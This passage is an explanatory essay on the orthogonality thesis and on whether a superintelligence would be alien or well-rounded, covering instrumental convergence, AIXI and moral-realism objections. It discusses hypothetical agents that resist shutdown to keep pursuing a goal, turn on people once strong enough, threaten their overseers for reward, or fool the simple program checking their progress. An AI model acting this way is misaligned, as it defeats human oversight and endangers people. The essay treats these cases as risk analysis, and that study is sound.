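# The orthogonality thesis, and whether a superintelligence would be alien or well-rounded by default

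## What the orthogonality thesis says, and what "alien" and "well-rounded" mean

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any ultimate goal. If it is true, a machine far more intelligent than any human could devote itself to curing disease or to counting grains of sand, and no one could tell which from its intelligence alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard statement in 2012, and it has since become a common starting point for arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous.

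A contrasting view is that a very capable machine would probably turn out much like the capable people we know. They are usually good at more than one thing and care about more than one thing, and their motives keep one another in check.

Both views concern superintelligence. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines it as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess.

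### Intelligence and the goals it serves

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence more narrowly than everyday speech does, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An intelligent agent in this sense foresees what its actions will lead to and picks the ones that achieve its goals, whether or not those goals are sensible.

Some philosophers use "rationality" to mean more than this, and Bostrom illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and perhaps it is. But the man can still predict the agony correctly and make and carry out plans, so his intelligence in Bostrom's sense is intact.

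A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is "merely a stepping stone" to a final goal (Häggström, 2021, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*).

Bostrom's everyday example of the second kind is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants a completed tax form for its own sake. People file because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of things they do want. A parent's wish for a child to be happy is usually final, because the parent doesn't want the happiness for the sake of anything else. The same act can serve either kind of goal. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital that sets out the thesis as the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky understands it, gives the example of fetching milk from the refrigerator. One person wants to drink the milk and another simply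 wants to have fetched it, and the errand is about equally hard for both.

The thesis concerns only final goals, not instrumental goals, which any clever agent will constantly revise as it learns. Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, more or less every point stands for an agent that could exist in principle.

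Bostrom compares this with David Hume's theory of motivation. Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A person who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, his theory answers the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at certain beliefs, for example about what is good, and that these beliefs would give it certain motives. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves, because an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them.

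The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions, and Bostrom names some. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motives, because storing them takes memory and connecting them to the system's decisions takes processing power. These limits rule out only some unintelligent agents, but another exception applies to intelligent ones. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid "might not remain intelligent for very long". Such an agent can exist, but it is unstable. Much of the serious opposition to the thesis amounts to the claim that many more goals are unstable in this way than Bostrom supposed.

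### Possible, easy and likely

Three different claims go by the name of orthogonality, and people who argue about it are often defending one while their opponents attack another.

Weak orthogonality is the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Arbital describes it as a claim about which designs are possible, not which ones anyone would want to build. It doesn't have to hold for every type of design. For example, some theoretical agents can only care about their own sensory input, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make them care about creating diamonds. Weak orthogonality only requires that some other design could care about diamonds.

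Strong orthogonality is the claim that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. Arbital explains it with a bribe. Suppose that aliens offered to pay people a fortune for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and a superintelligent version of them would have less. On the strong thesis, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as the bribed superintelligence. Where the goal itself is hopeless, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, no bribe would help and the thesis promises nothing. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, puts the strong claim in terms of code:

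complexity of the agent ≈ complexity of its intelligence + complexity of its goal

The strong claim could be false while the weak one is true. For example, an agent might keep wanting paperclips only if a defect stopped it from reflecting on how pointless they are, and that defect might also make it a worse planner. Arbital accepts that any special difficulty in keeping a goal would count against the thesis. In the discussion under the page, Yudkowsky proposes a threshold: a paperclip-making agent should be able to reach 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources, and roughly the same level of technology. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies that even with a threshold of 50%, he would call the claim very likely but 99% confidence would be far too high. He also thinks that if some goals do carry a penalty, human values are more likely to carry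 one than paperclips, so a failure of strong orthogonality would not necessarily be good news.

(The adjectives are not standard. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), the "strong" thesis is that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, and the "weak" one that each is possible in some environment.)

A default claim is about which goals or traits a capable system will probably have if nobody takes special measures to shape them. Bostrom makes one in passing when he writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, makes a much bolder one, that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the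 wrong goals". The expectation that capable minds will be well-rounded is also a default claim and needs evidence just as much.

Let *i* be a level of intelligence, *g* a final goal and *m* the method by which people build a system. Weak orthogonality means that for nearly every pair (*i*, *g*), some possible agent has both. A default claim is about the probability P(*g* | *i*, *m*), which nobody can estimate without knowing something about *m*. Showing that an agent with a given goal is possible therefore doesn't show how likely people are to build one.

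Yet readers easily move from the first to the second, partly because of the vocabulary. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, an early defence of the thesis, summarises Bostrom as saying that goals and intelligence levels are "independent of each other", which sounds like a finding about how the two are related in practice. Taylor traces the problem to Bostrom's phrase "could in principle", because every combination might exist in the mathematical sense while some are far more natural and likely than others.

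Even if intelligence and goals were statistically independent, that would not make a dangerous AI likely. A system's intelligence would be no clue to its goals, but the way its developers trained it might still be an excellent one. Developers choose the data and the rewards, so a future AI would not be a random draw from the space of all possible minds. People sometimes picture it that way when they argue from the thesis to a prediction of disaster, with goals compatible with human life filling only a tiny part of that space. The thesis does not address whether developers' choices are enough to produce such goals. Bostrom rightly notes in a footnote that the thesis implies that most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

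Weak orthogonality matters because, if it is true, nobody can dismiss the danger by saying that anything so clever would be bound to be good. But it is only a claim about what is possible, so it can't show much more than that.

### Three questions about a mind

The question of whether a superintelligence would be "alien" or "well-rounded" is better split into three: how even its abilities are, how many motives it has, and how closely it resembles a human mind.

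The first is about the ability profile, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. By definition, a superintelligence can't be far below human level at some kinds of task, but its profile could still be uneven. It could be a million times better than people at algebra and only much better at diplomacy. A very uneven system might also be powerful enough to matter long before any system meets the definition.

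Whether motives limit one another matters more than how many there are. Someone who wants both money and the good opinion of their neighbours will pass up some chances to steal. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, objects to theoretical arguments about AI risk on this point in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks they rest on the unstated assumption that a system is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas his company's researchers find models to be psychologically far more complex.

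A mind is alien if its abilities, errors, motives or ways of thinking fall outside the human range. That range is narrower than it seems to humans. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem very different, but their brains had nearly the same structure, and their minds are close together in the space of all possible minds. An intelligent extraterrestrial would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also distinguishes unfamiliar motives from unfamiliar thinking, and writes that an artificial intellect might easily avoid some human biases but still make mistakes "that not even the most hapless human would make".

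A superintelligence could be well-rounded in its abilities but not in its motives. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its abilities are broad, because turning a planet into paperclips takes physics, engineering, economics and skill at dealing with people who object. But it has a single motive, and nothing about that motive is human. A digital copy of a human brain, sped up and improved, might keep its broad abilities, its mixed motives and its human character. The extraterrestrial from a social species could be both well-rounded and alien, with wide abilities and many motives in balance, while being thoroughly strange to us.

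None of the three answers determines whether a mind is safe. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a superintelligence that has one overriding goal, to serve humanity, and no wish to rebel. It is as narrow as the paperclip maximizer and hardly more human. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, likewise argues that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Conversely, a mind might have several balanced, recognisably human motives, and one of them might be cruelty.

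The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that the paperclip maximizer shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values. But it objects that the example also assumes, without argument, that such a thin goal would survive as the agent reflected on and rebuilt itself. That assumption is a prediction about what would happen, not just a claim about what is possible.

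The example is frightening because of a companion idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so agents that want very different things may pursue the same means. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. A paperclip maximizer needs no malice to resist being switched off, since a dismantled machine makes no paperclips. Even a target of 32 paperclips might not make it stop, because an agent with no other goals could spend ever more resources on checking the count. How far this supports predictions is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point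 of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and doubts that anyone has defined the idea clearly enough for it to predict anything. Thorstad's bank example seems the more useful objection, because it connects the danger to the question about motives. An agent that cares about fewer things has fewer reasons to hold back from seeking power.

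### What could count as evidence

Weak orthogonality has to be judged mostly by argument. Even many examples of kind, highly intelligent agents would not refute it, because it allows for them. To refute it, someone would have to show that high intelligence is incompatible with some large class of goals. A single convincing design for a highly intelligent agent with a worthless goal would strongly support it.

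Strong orthogonality is about whether some goals put an agent at a disadvantage, so the relevant evidence compares agents that differ only in their goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists results that would count against its position. One is that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even when their basic picture of the world changes. Another is that, in complex environments, agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely beat agents that pursue intelligence for its own sake.

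A claim about what happens by default needs evidence about how often it happens. To study how even abilities are, researchers can test many people, animals or AI systems on many tasks and see whether those that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. If they do, a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, will account for much of the variation. This result only describes how members of the tested group differ from one another. All humans share a basic brain design that machines lack, so a pattern found among humans may not hold for machines.

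Motives are harder to count. An agent with one final goal can act as if it had several while that serves its goal, so making goals conflict and watching what it gives up may not reveal its motives. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine cooperates with people until it expects to calculate more digits by destroying them, and then its behaviour changes at once. Good conduct in ordinary situations is therefore weak evidence about motives. Better evidence would come from observing the agent's conduct when the stakes are high and nobody seems to be watching, or from directly examining the mechanisms that produce its choices.

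Mistakes are the best evidence of whether a machine works like people do, because two systems can reach the same right answer in quite different ways. A machine that makes the same mistakes as people is more likely to be working as they do. Surveys are a different kind of evidence because they record what people believe about these questions, and how much weight the answers deserve depends on what the respondents know.

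Most of the data on ability and motive comes from human and animal minds, which are all products of evolution. Current AI systems are a closer comparison to a superintelligence because they come from training, but they learned largely from text that humans wrote. If they turn out to resemble people, it will be hard to tell how much of the resemblance comes from intelligence and how much from that text.

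## Arguments that any goal can go with high intelligence

Weak orthogonality requires only that, for almost any goal, some highly intelligent agent could have it. Its defenders therefore try to describe such agents or show that they must be possible. It is easiest to start with a program simple enough that we can see every step.

### A planner that takes its goal as an input

Suppose an agent stands in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Each turn it steps left or right. Reaching cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. The agent prefers rewards sooner, so it multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every step needed to reach it.

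One standard way to plan is to calculate a value for each cell. The program starts by giving the rewarded cell a value of 1 and every other cell 0. It then repeatedly updates all the other cells, setting each to 0.9 times the value of its higher-valued neighbour. After the first pass, cell 4 has a value of 0.9. After the second, cell 3 has a value of 0.81, and after the fourth the values stop changing. The agent then walks towards the higher values.

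Now suppose somebody moves the reward to cell 1.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (start) | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in cell 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | right, right |
| Reward in cell 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | left, left |

The new route mirrors the old one. The plan is again worth 0.81, and the same program again needs four passes to find it. Bostrom argues more generally that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal.

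Planning to reach either end of the corridor takes the same amount of work because the two ends are alike. If cell 1 were behind a locked door, the agent would also have to plan how to get the key. That extra work comes from the goal itself, and even strong orthogonality allows for it.

A sceptic can reply that the example assumes what it sets out to show. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes this objection to decision theory in general, which assumes from the start that what an agent knows is independent of what it values. In living things, perception and learning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Stuart Armstrong accepts part of the point in *General purpose intelligence*. The thesis is trivially true of an agent built with a separate utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), because its designers can swap that function for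 another. But neural networks and humans have no such separate part.

The trivial case may be enough for weak orthogonality, which requires only one design that works. It would be more interesting if intelligence and goals also stayed separate in systems that learn, because nobody can give an agent a complete map of the real world. "Zero-shot" reinforcement learning provides some evidence that they do. In this approach, an agent first learns about its surroundings without any rewards and only then receives a goal.

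In the corridor, such an agent would learn where each way of walking leads. If it walks right from the middle, it reaches cell 4 after one step and cell 5 after two, so those cells get weights of 0.9 and 0.81. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for what a way of walking is worth:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s^+} M^{\pi}(s, s^+)\, r(s^+)$$

Here π is the way of walking, *s* is the starting cell, *M* is the weight of each cell *s*⁺ that the agent will visit, and *r* is the reward in that cell. *M* contains everything the agent has learned about the corridor and *r* contains the goal, so changing the goal means multiplying the same weights by different rewards.

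This works reasonably well outside corridors. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Touati and colleagues trained agents of this kind on recordings of simulated bodies moving, without any rewards. When the agents later received new tasks, they did about 80% as well as the best methods trained on each task alone. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that a finite agent can't keep a separate plan ready for every possible reward, so it has to treat some different rewards as the same. This limits how many goals one agent can serve, but it doesn't rule out any particular goal, because a designer could build another agent for the goals that the first one confuses.

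### Making cubes for pay and for their own sake

These agents are a long way from superintelligence. Yudkowsky's argument about the aliens who pay for paperclips applies to minds at any level. He and Nate Soares restate it with tiny titanium cubes in *Orthogonality*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book of that name. It has four steps:

1. Some mind could make cubes very efficiently if the pay were high enough.
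2. To do so, it must be able to work out which actions lead to the most cubes.
3. That calculation doesn't depend on why anyone wants the cubes.
4. So another mind could contain the same calculation and do whatever comes out on top, without being paid.

Many people feel that a highly intelligent mind that makes cubes would eventually notice that cubes are boring. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with the example of a person who has to sell cubes to feed a family. That person may well find cubes boring, but will keep selling them unless something else pays just as well. The mind isn't making cubes for money, and it has even less reason to stop, because it doesn't base its choices on what is fun or meaningful.

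Another objection is that a mind that cares only about making cubes would lack useful motives such as curiosity. Arbital replies that it would do science whenever science led to more cubes. Anyone who thinks curiosity would help is claiming to know a better way to make cubes, which a clever enough agent would also know. This reply is convincing for an agent that is already clever, but a beginner that hasn't yet learned that exploring is useful might still do worse than a curious one.

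The third step is the most open to doubt. In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano suggests that large minds may have no general-purpose machinery that can serve any goal, because the goal has to shape the machinery at many levels. An agent with a complicated goal would then have to do more work than an agent with a simple one. Or a large mind might contain many internal processes that are good at spreading themselves, and keeping them all working toward one overall goal might take constant effort. Christiano offers these as guesses, and puts more weight on how little anyone understands about large minds.

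Even if he is right and strong orthogonality is slightly false, the penalty could be too small to make much practical difference. Christiano imagines two projects racing to develop the most powerful AI, with productivity typically varying by a factor of two. A 5% handicap would then lower a project's chance of being the more productive one from 50% to about 48%.

Arbital lists a cruder argument based on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 designs, and any claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be wrong. A commenter objects that there are plenty of integers too, and none of them has two different prime factorisations. This is a good objection because it shows that the argument proves too much, so the number of designs settles very little by itself.

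The payment argument is better because it identifies the mechanisms the agent would use. It also doesn't extend to absurd cases, such as a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. That belief would make the agent's predictions, and therefore its plans, worse, while a preference for cubes wouldn't affect its predictions.

### AIXI, an ideal reward-seeker

Armstrong's argument is more mathematical. He starts from AIXI, a hypothetical agent that he calls the best in theory. The meaning of "best" here depends on how intelligence is scored.

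Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to Bostrom's sense of the word, but it measures results. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's score is:

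$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π. Each μ is an environment in *E*, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so 2^(−*K*(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

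Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure because it would earn a lot of reward in one rather complicated environment, chess, and very little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter think it would score lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

*V* depends on the agent's rewards, and the environment μ includes the rule for giving them. The corridor with a reward on the right and the corridor with a reward on the left are therefore two environments, and an agent has to do well in both to get the highest score. By this definition, an intelligent agent can pursue many different goals, as long as they are given to it as rewards. Oddly, a brilliant paperclip maximizer that ignored its rewards would get a low score.

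AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule by which it chooses each action. The rule can be split into two steps. The first gives a weight *w* to every possible history of the agent's life, and the second uses those weights to pick the next action:

$$w(a_{1:m}, x_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

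$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \big[r_k + r_{k+1} + \cdots + r_m\big]\; w(a_{1:m}, x_{1:m})$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *k*, *m* | the present step, and the last step of the agent's life |
| *a*, *r* | an action and a reward; the small letter or number gives the step |
| *x* | everything the agent receives in one step: an observation and the reward *r* |
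| 1:*m* | all the steps from the first to the last |
| *q* | a program that might be generating the agent's world |
| *U* | a universal computer, which can run any program |
| *U*(*q*, *a*) = *x* | program *q*, given these actions, produces these observations and rewards |
| *w* | the weight of a possible history: the combined weight of all the programs that would produce it |
| ℓ(*q*) | the length of *q* in bits, so that 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) gives short programs more weight |
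| Σ | add up over all the possibilities written underneath |
| max, arg max | the highest value that any action achieves, and the action that achieves it |

AIXI considers every program that could be producing its world, drops those that don't fit what it has seen so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. Then it looks ahead through every sequence of actions and responses until the end of its life, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward.

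The reward appears twice in the formula, in the square brackets as the total that AIXI tries to maximize, and in the output that each program *q* has to produce. The formula is the same whatever the reward is given for. Armstrong concludes that anyone who can measure a goal can attach a reward to it, and that AIXI will then pursue that goal with all its intelligence.

But AIXI maximizes the reward itself, rather than whatever people reward it for. If people rewarded it for making paperclips, it might get more reward by threatening them, and Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among its possible behaviours. To allow for goals other than reward, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function, and proved that a best way of acting still exists for any continuous one. "Continuous" means,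 roughly, that a long enough stretch of the agent's history determines the utility to any desired precision. Even so, the utility is a function only of the agent's own actions and perceptions, so it can't depend on paperclips the agent will never see.

AIXI is "best" only on average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may do better in any single environment. The weights also make simple reward rules more likely at the outset than complicated ones, so AIXI isn't quite neutral between goals that it has to learn.

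The choice of *U* matters too, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a machine that makes AIXI almost certain, at the start, that departing from an arbitrary routine will mean zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to the routine unless it expects very little reward from it, and never discovers its mistake because it never tries anything else. This version of AIXI can have close to the minimum intelligence when measured with a different machine.

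This weakens the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent, but it doesn't favour some goals over others, since the trap works whatever the agent is rewarded for. It does support the worry about curiosity. Leike and Hutter note that a separate drive to explore would reduce the problem, so an agent that pursues only reward can earn less of it than one that also has a drive to explore.

### From the ideal agent to a real one

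AIXI could never exist, because it would need unlimited computing power. Armstrong next imagines a super-agent like AIXI that has some goal G and designs the most effective AI it can to pursue G within the laws of physics. He argues that the designer can be impossible, because if its design would work, then such an AI could exist.

An unlimited designer would certainly find the best physically possible agent for G, but that doesn't show the agent would be highly intelligent, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks that certain goals severely limit the intelligence of any mind that has them will say that even the best agent for such a goal would be mediocre.

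Armstrong replies by spelling out what this sceptic has to accept. There must be a goal G for which all of the following are true:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and a deep knowledge of AI.
4. A rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G itself.
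5. Nor could any society of aliens.
6. No pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient intelligence to follow G.
7. No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

He admits that the later claims follow from the first, so the list makes the first claim harder to accept but doesn't provide seven separate pieces of evidence. The fourth item is the most persuasive, because companies, armies and governments do get capable people to pursue almost anything. But those people mostly want pay, safety or approval. A sceptic can say that the organisation pursues G only because someone with ordinary human motives keeps directing it towards G.

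Armstrong answers this by building the incentive into the machine. He begins with a person who obeys orders at gunpoint. The gunman doesn't have to be clever, as long as he can tell whether the person is making progress. A designer could likewise take a capable system that cares about its own survival and join it to a simple program that measures progress towards G and threatens to erase the system if there isn't any. The combined system would then pursue G with all the intelligence of the capable part. Its weak point is the measurement, because a clever system under threat has a strong incentive to fool the simple program.

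He has a stronger argument involving what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone connected an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G, the AI could ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best achieves G. The pair would then act like a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could have G must therefore say that nobody could build an Oracle, or that it would stop working when someone used it for G. Both are hard to believe, because any superintelligence has to be good at predicting the results of its actions. Still, the argument assumes that a system can predict that well without having goals of its own that get in the way. The human-level AI would also have to think of the right actions to ask about.

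### If beliefs can motivate by themselves

All these arguments separate facts from desires, as Hume did. Arbital describes a paperclip maximizer as an agent that asks only factual questions, about how many paperclips an action would produce and which action would produce the most, and never asks whether it *ought* to make paperclips. If Hume was wrong, though, some facts might motivate any agent that learned them. Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could still be true in that case.

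One option is the overriding desire mentioned earlier. Desires can outweigh beliefs in people, who often stay in bed even when they are convinced that they should get up early. A designer would have to make the desire for G stronger than the pull of any belief, which seems possible unless that pull has no upper limit.

Alternatively, an agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. To predict people, it would have to know that they think suffering is bad. But that is a belief about people, and the agent could hold it without thinking suffering is bad itself.

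Bostrom's last suggestion is a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, so a theory about how beliefs affect desires would not apply to it. Armstrong's rough test for goals helps explain what it would mean for such a system to have a final goal. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. Bostrom's suggestion works by that test, but a "final goal" is then a pattern in what the system does, which is less than wanting something for its own sake.

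Bostrom needs only one of these to be possible, so anyone who argues that moral truths would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind has to rule out all of them.

### Exceptions and limits

Armstrong writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and he excludes from it goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. The obvious example is Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid, and a subtler one is an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Armstrong's strangest example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. That statement is, roughly, a truth that this being could not prove, so the agent could not achieve its goal by becoming more intelligent.

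He also leaves out goals that are too complex for the agent to use. An agent can't function if its goal would take five planets to write down, or twenty years to check each time. He does allow impossible goals. For example, an intelligent agent could set out to disprove a basic rule of logic. It would soon realise that this means proving logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

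Another limit affects agents that have to learn their goal from rewards. Hutter points out that rewards can be very scarce, as when an agent gets +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and nothing in between. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after one particular sequence of 20 left and right moves. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 such sequences, so without any hints it will need more than 500,000 attempts on average. With 100 moves there are about 10^30 sequences, and no real agent would ever find the right one. Intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. But scarce rewards only limit which goals an agent can learn by trial and error. An agent could still have the same goal if its designers built it in, and could easily achieve it if they also told it the sequence.

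AIXI's uncomputability is a bigger problem for Armstrong's argument. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no ordinary program can converge on AIXI's choices, however long it runs. One reason is that there may be no way to establish that two actions are equally good. Leike and Hutter also showed that a program can converge on the choices of a slightly altered version of AIXI, which settles for a nearly best action, but nobody can tell when the program has run for long enough.

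The programs people have built based on AIXI are much more modest. Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. It worked with a different reward in each game, but its level of intelligence was very low.

AIXI also can't reason about itself. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI, so it never considers a world that contains AIXI. It therefore can't work out what would happen if it changed its own goal. This matters because some of the most serious objections to orthogonality concern goals that change as an agent grows. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) have extended the theory to agents that can reason about worlds containing agents like themselves.

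Arbital also describes designs for agents that reason about future versions of themselves and keep whatever goal their designers choose. As of early 2017, the time these agents needed grew roughly as 2^(2^*n*), where *n* is the size of the statements they reason about. That is about four billion steps when *n* is 5, and more than 10^300 when *n* is 10.

The mathematics therefore covers agents with impossibly large amounts of computing power, and the working examples are small. For a superintelligence that could physically exist, the case rests mainly on the payment and Oracle arguments. Arbital adds that nobody knows of a reason why engineers could scale down an ideal agent that wants people to be happy but not one that wants paperclips. Christiano thinks the only robust argument is the one from agents with unlimited computing power, and he notes that it doesn't settle the question of efficiency.

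Together, these arguments make weak orthogonality very likely for goals that an agent can represent, and strong orthogonality plausible but unproven. They show that such agents are possible, but they don't show that anyone is likely to build one.

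## Arguments that a superintelligence would see what is worth wanting

The planner in the corridor did not evaluate whether its reward was worth reaching. Many people doubt that a superintelligence could fail to do so. In humans, intelligence seems to include the ability to tell sensible aims from silly ones, so a far more intelligent mind ought to notice that making paperclips is not worth destroying a planet. Philosophers have tried to turn this suspicion into arguments.

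### Moral facts that motivate

The most direct argument is that moral truth would win the machine over by itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who doubts this, has worked out what it would take. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treated it as one of four challenges to Bostrom's account of what AI systems would want, and judged all four far from conclusive. In his 2021 paper on orthogonality he names the assumptions it needs and calls the whole package the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

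1. There are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and still denies that a superintelligence must be moral. He gives the example of an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives friends sound advice but feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that the professor could exist. They deny that the professor makes a genuine moral judgement in saying "I ought to keep my promise". Perhaps the professor only means that other people would call it an obligation.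 On their view, the judgement isn't genuine because the motive is missing, however intelligent the professor is. The same goes for a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. If internalism is true, the machine's declaration was not sincere, which Dung says is "not comforting".

His reply works, but it implies that if there are moral facts, a machine that makes no genuine moral judgements doesn't know them. A realist could say that a mind ignorant of these facts is not a superintelligence. But this ignorance wouldn't hold the machine back, since it could still predict people's moral judgements without sharing them and design a better paperclip factory.

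Many internalists hold a weaker view. Some think moral judgements motivate anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximizer may be neither. Others think the motivation is real but stronger desires can defeat it, which leaves room for Bostrom's agent with an overriding desire. Realism and internalism each have many defenders among philosophers, but Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers accept both than the popularity of each suggests.

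*Against Coercion* (2026) restates the argument with a different condition. If moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the true values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also observes that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. A machine might therefore know the moral law and break it too. The argument depends on what makes a machine a genuine moral agent, and if that includes caring about morality, the argument is circular.

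A machine that did obey the moral facts might not be good for us either. Häggström takes up a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, so only the total of pleasure minus suffering counts. A perfectly moral machine would then have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the machine would replace them. Bostrom suggested that people, if they had a choice, could compromise by keeping the Milky Way and giving up the rest, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies to turn into hedonium. Dung thinks that if human extinction were morally best, we probably ought not to resist it.

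### Reason in a richer sense

The realist may have a broader idea of reason than Bostrom's, and Parfit's example of a man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays is a good test of it. The man has no false beliefs. He knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Parfit still thought him irrational, because the fact that a pain will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

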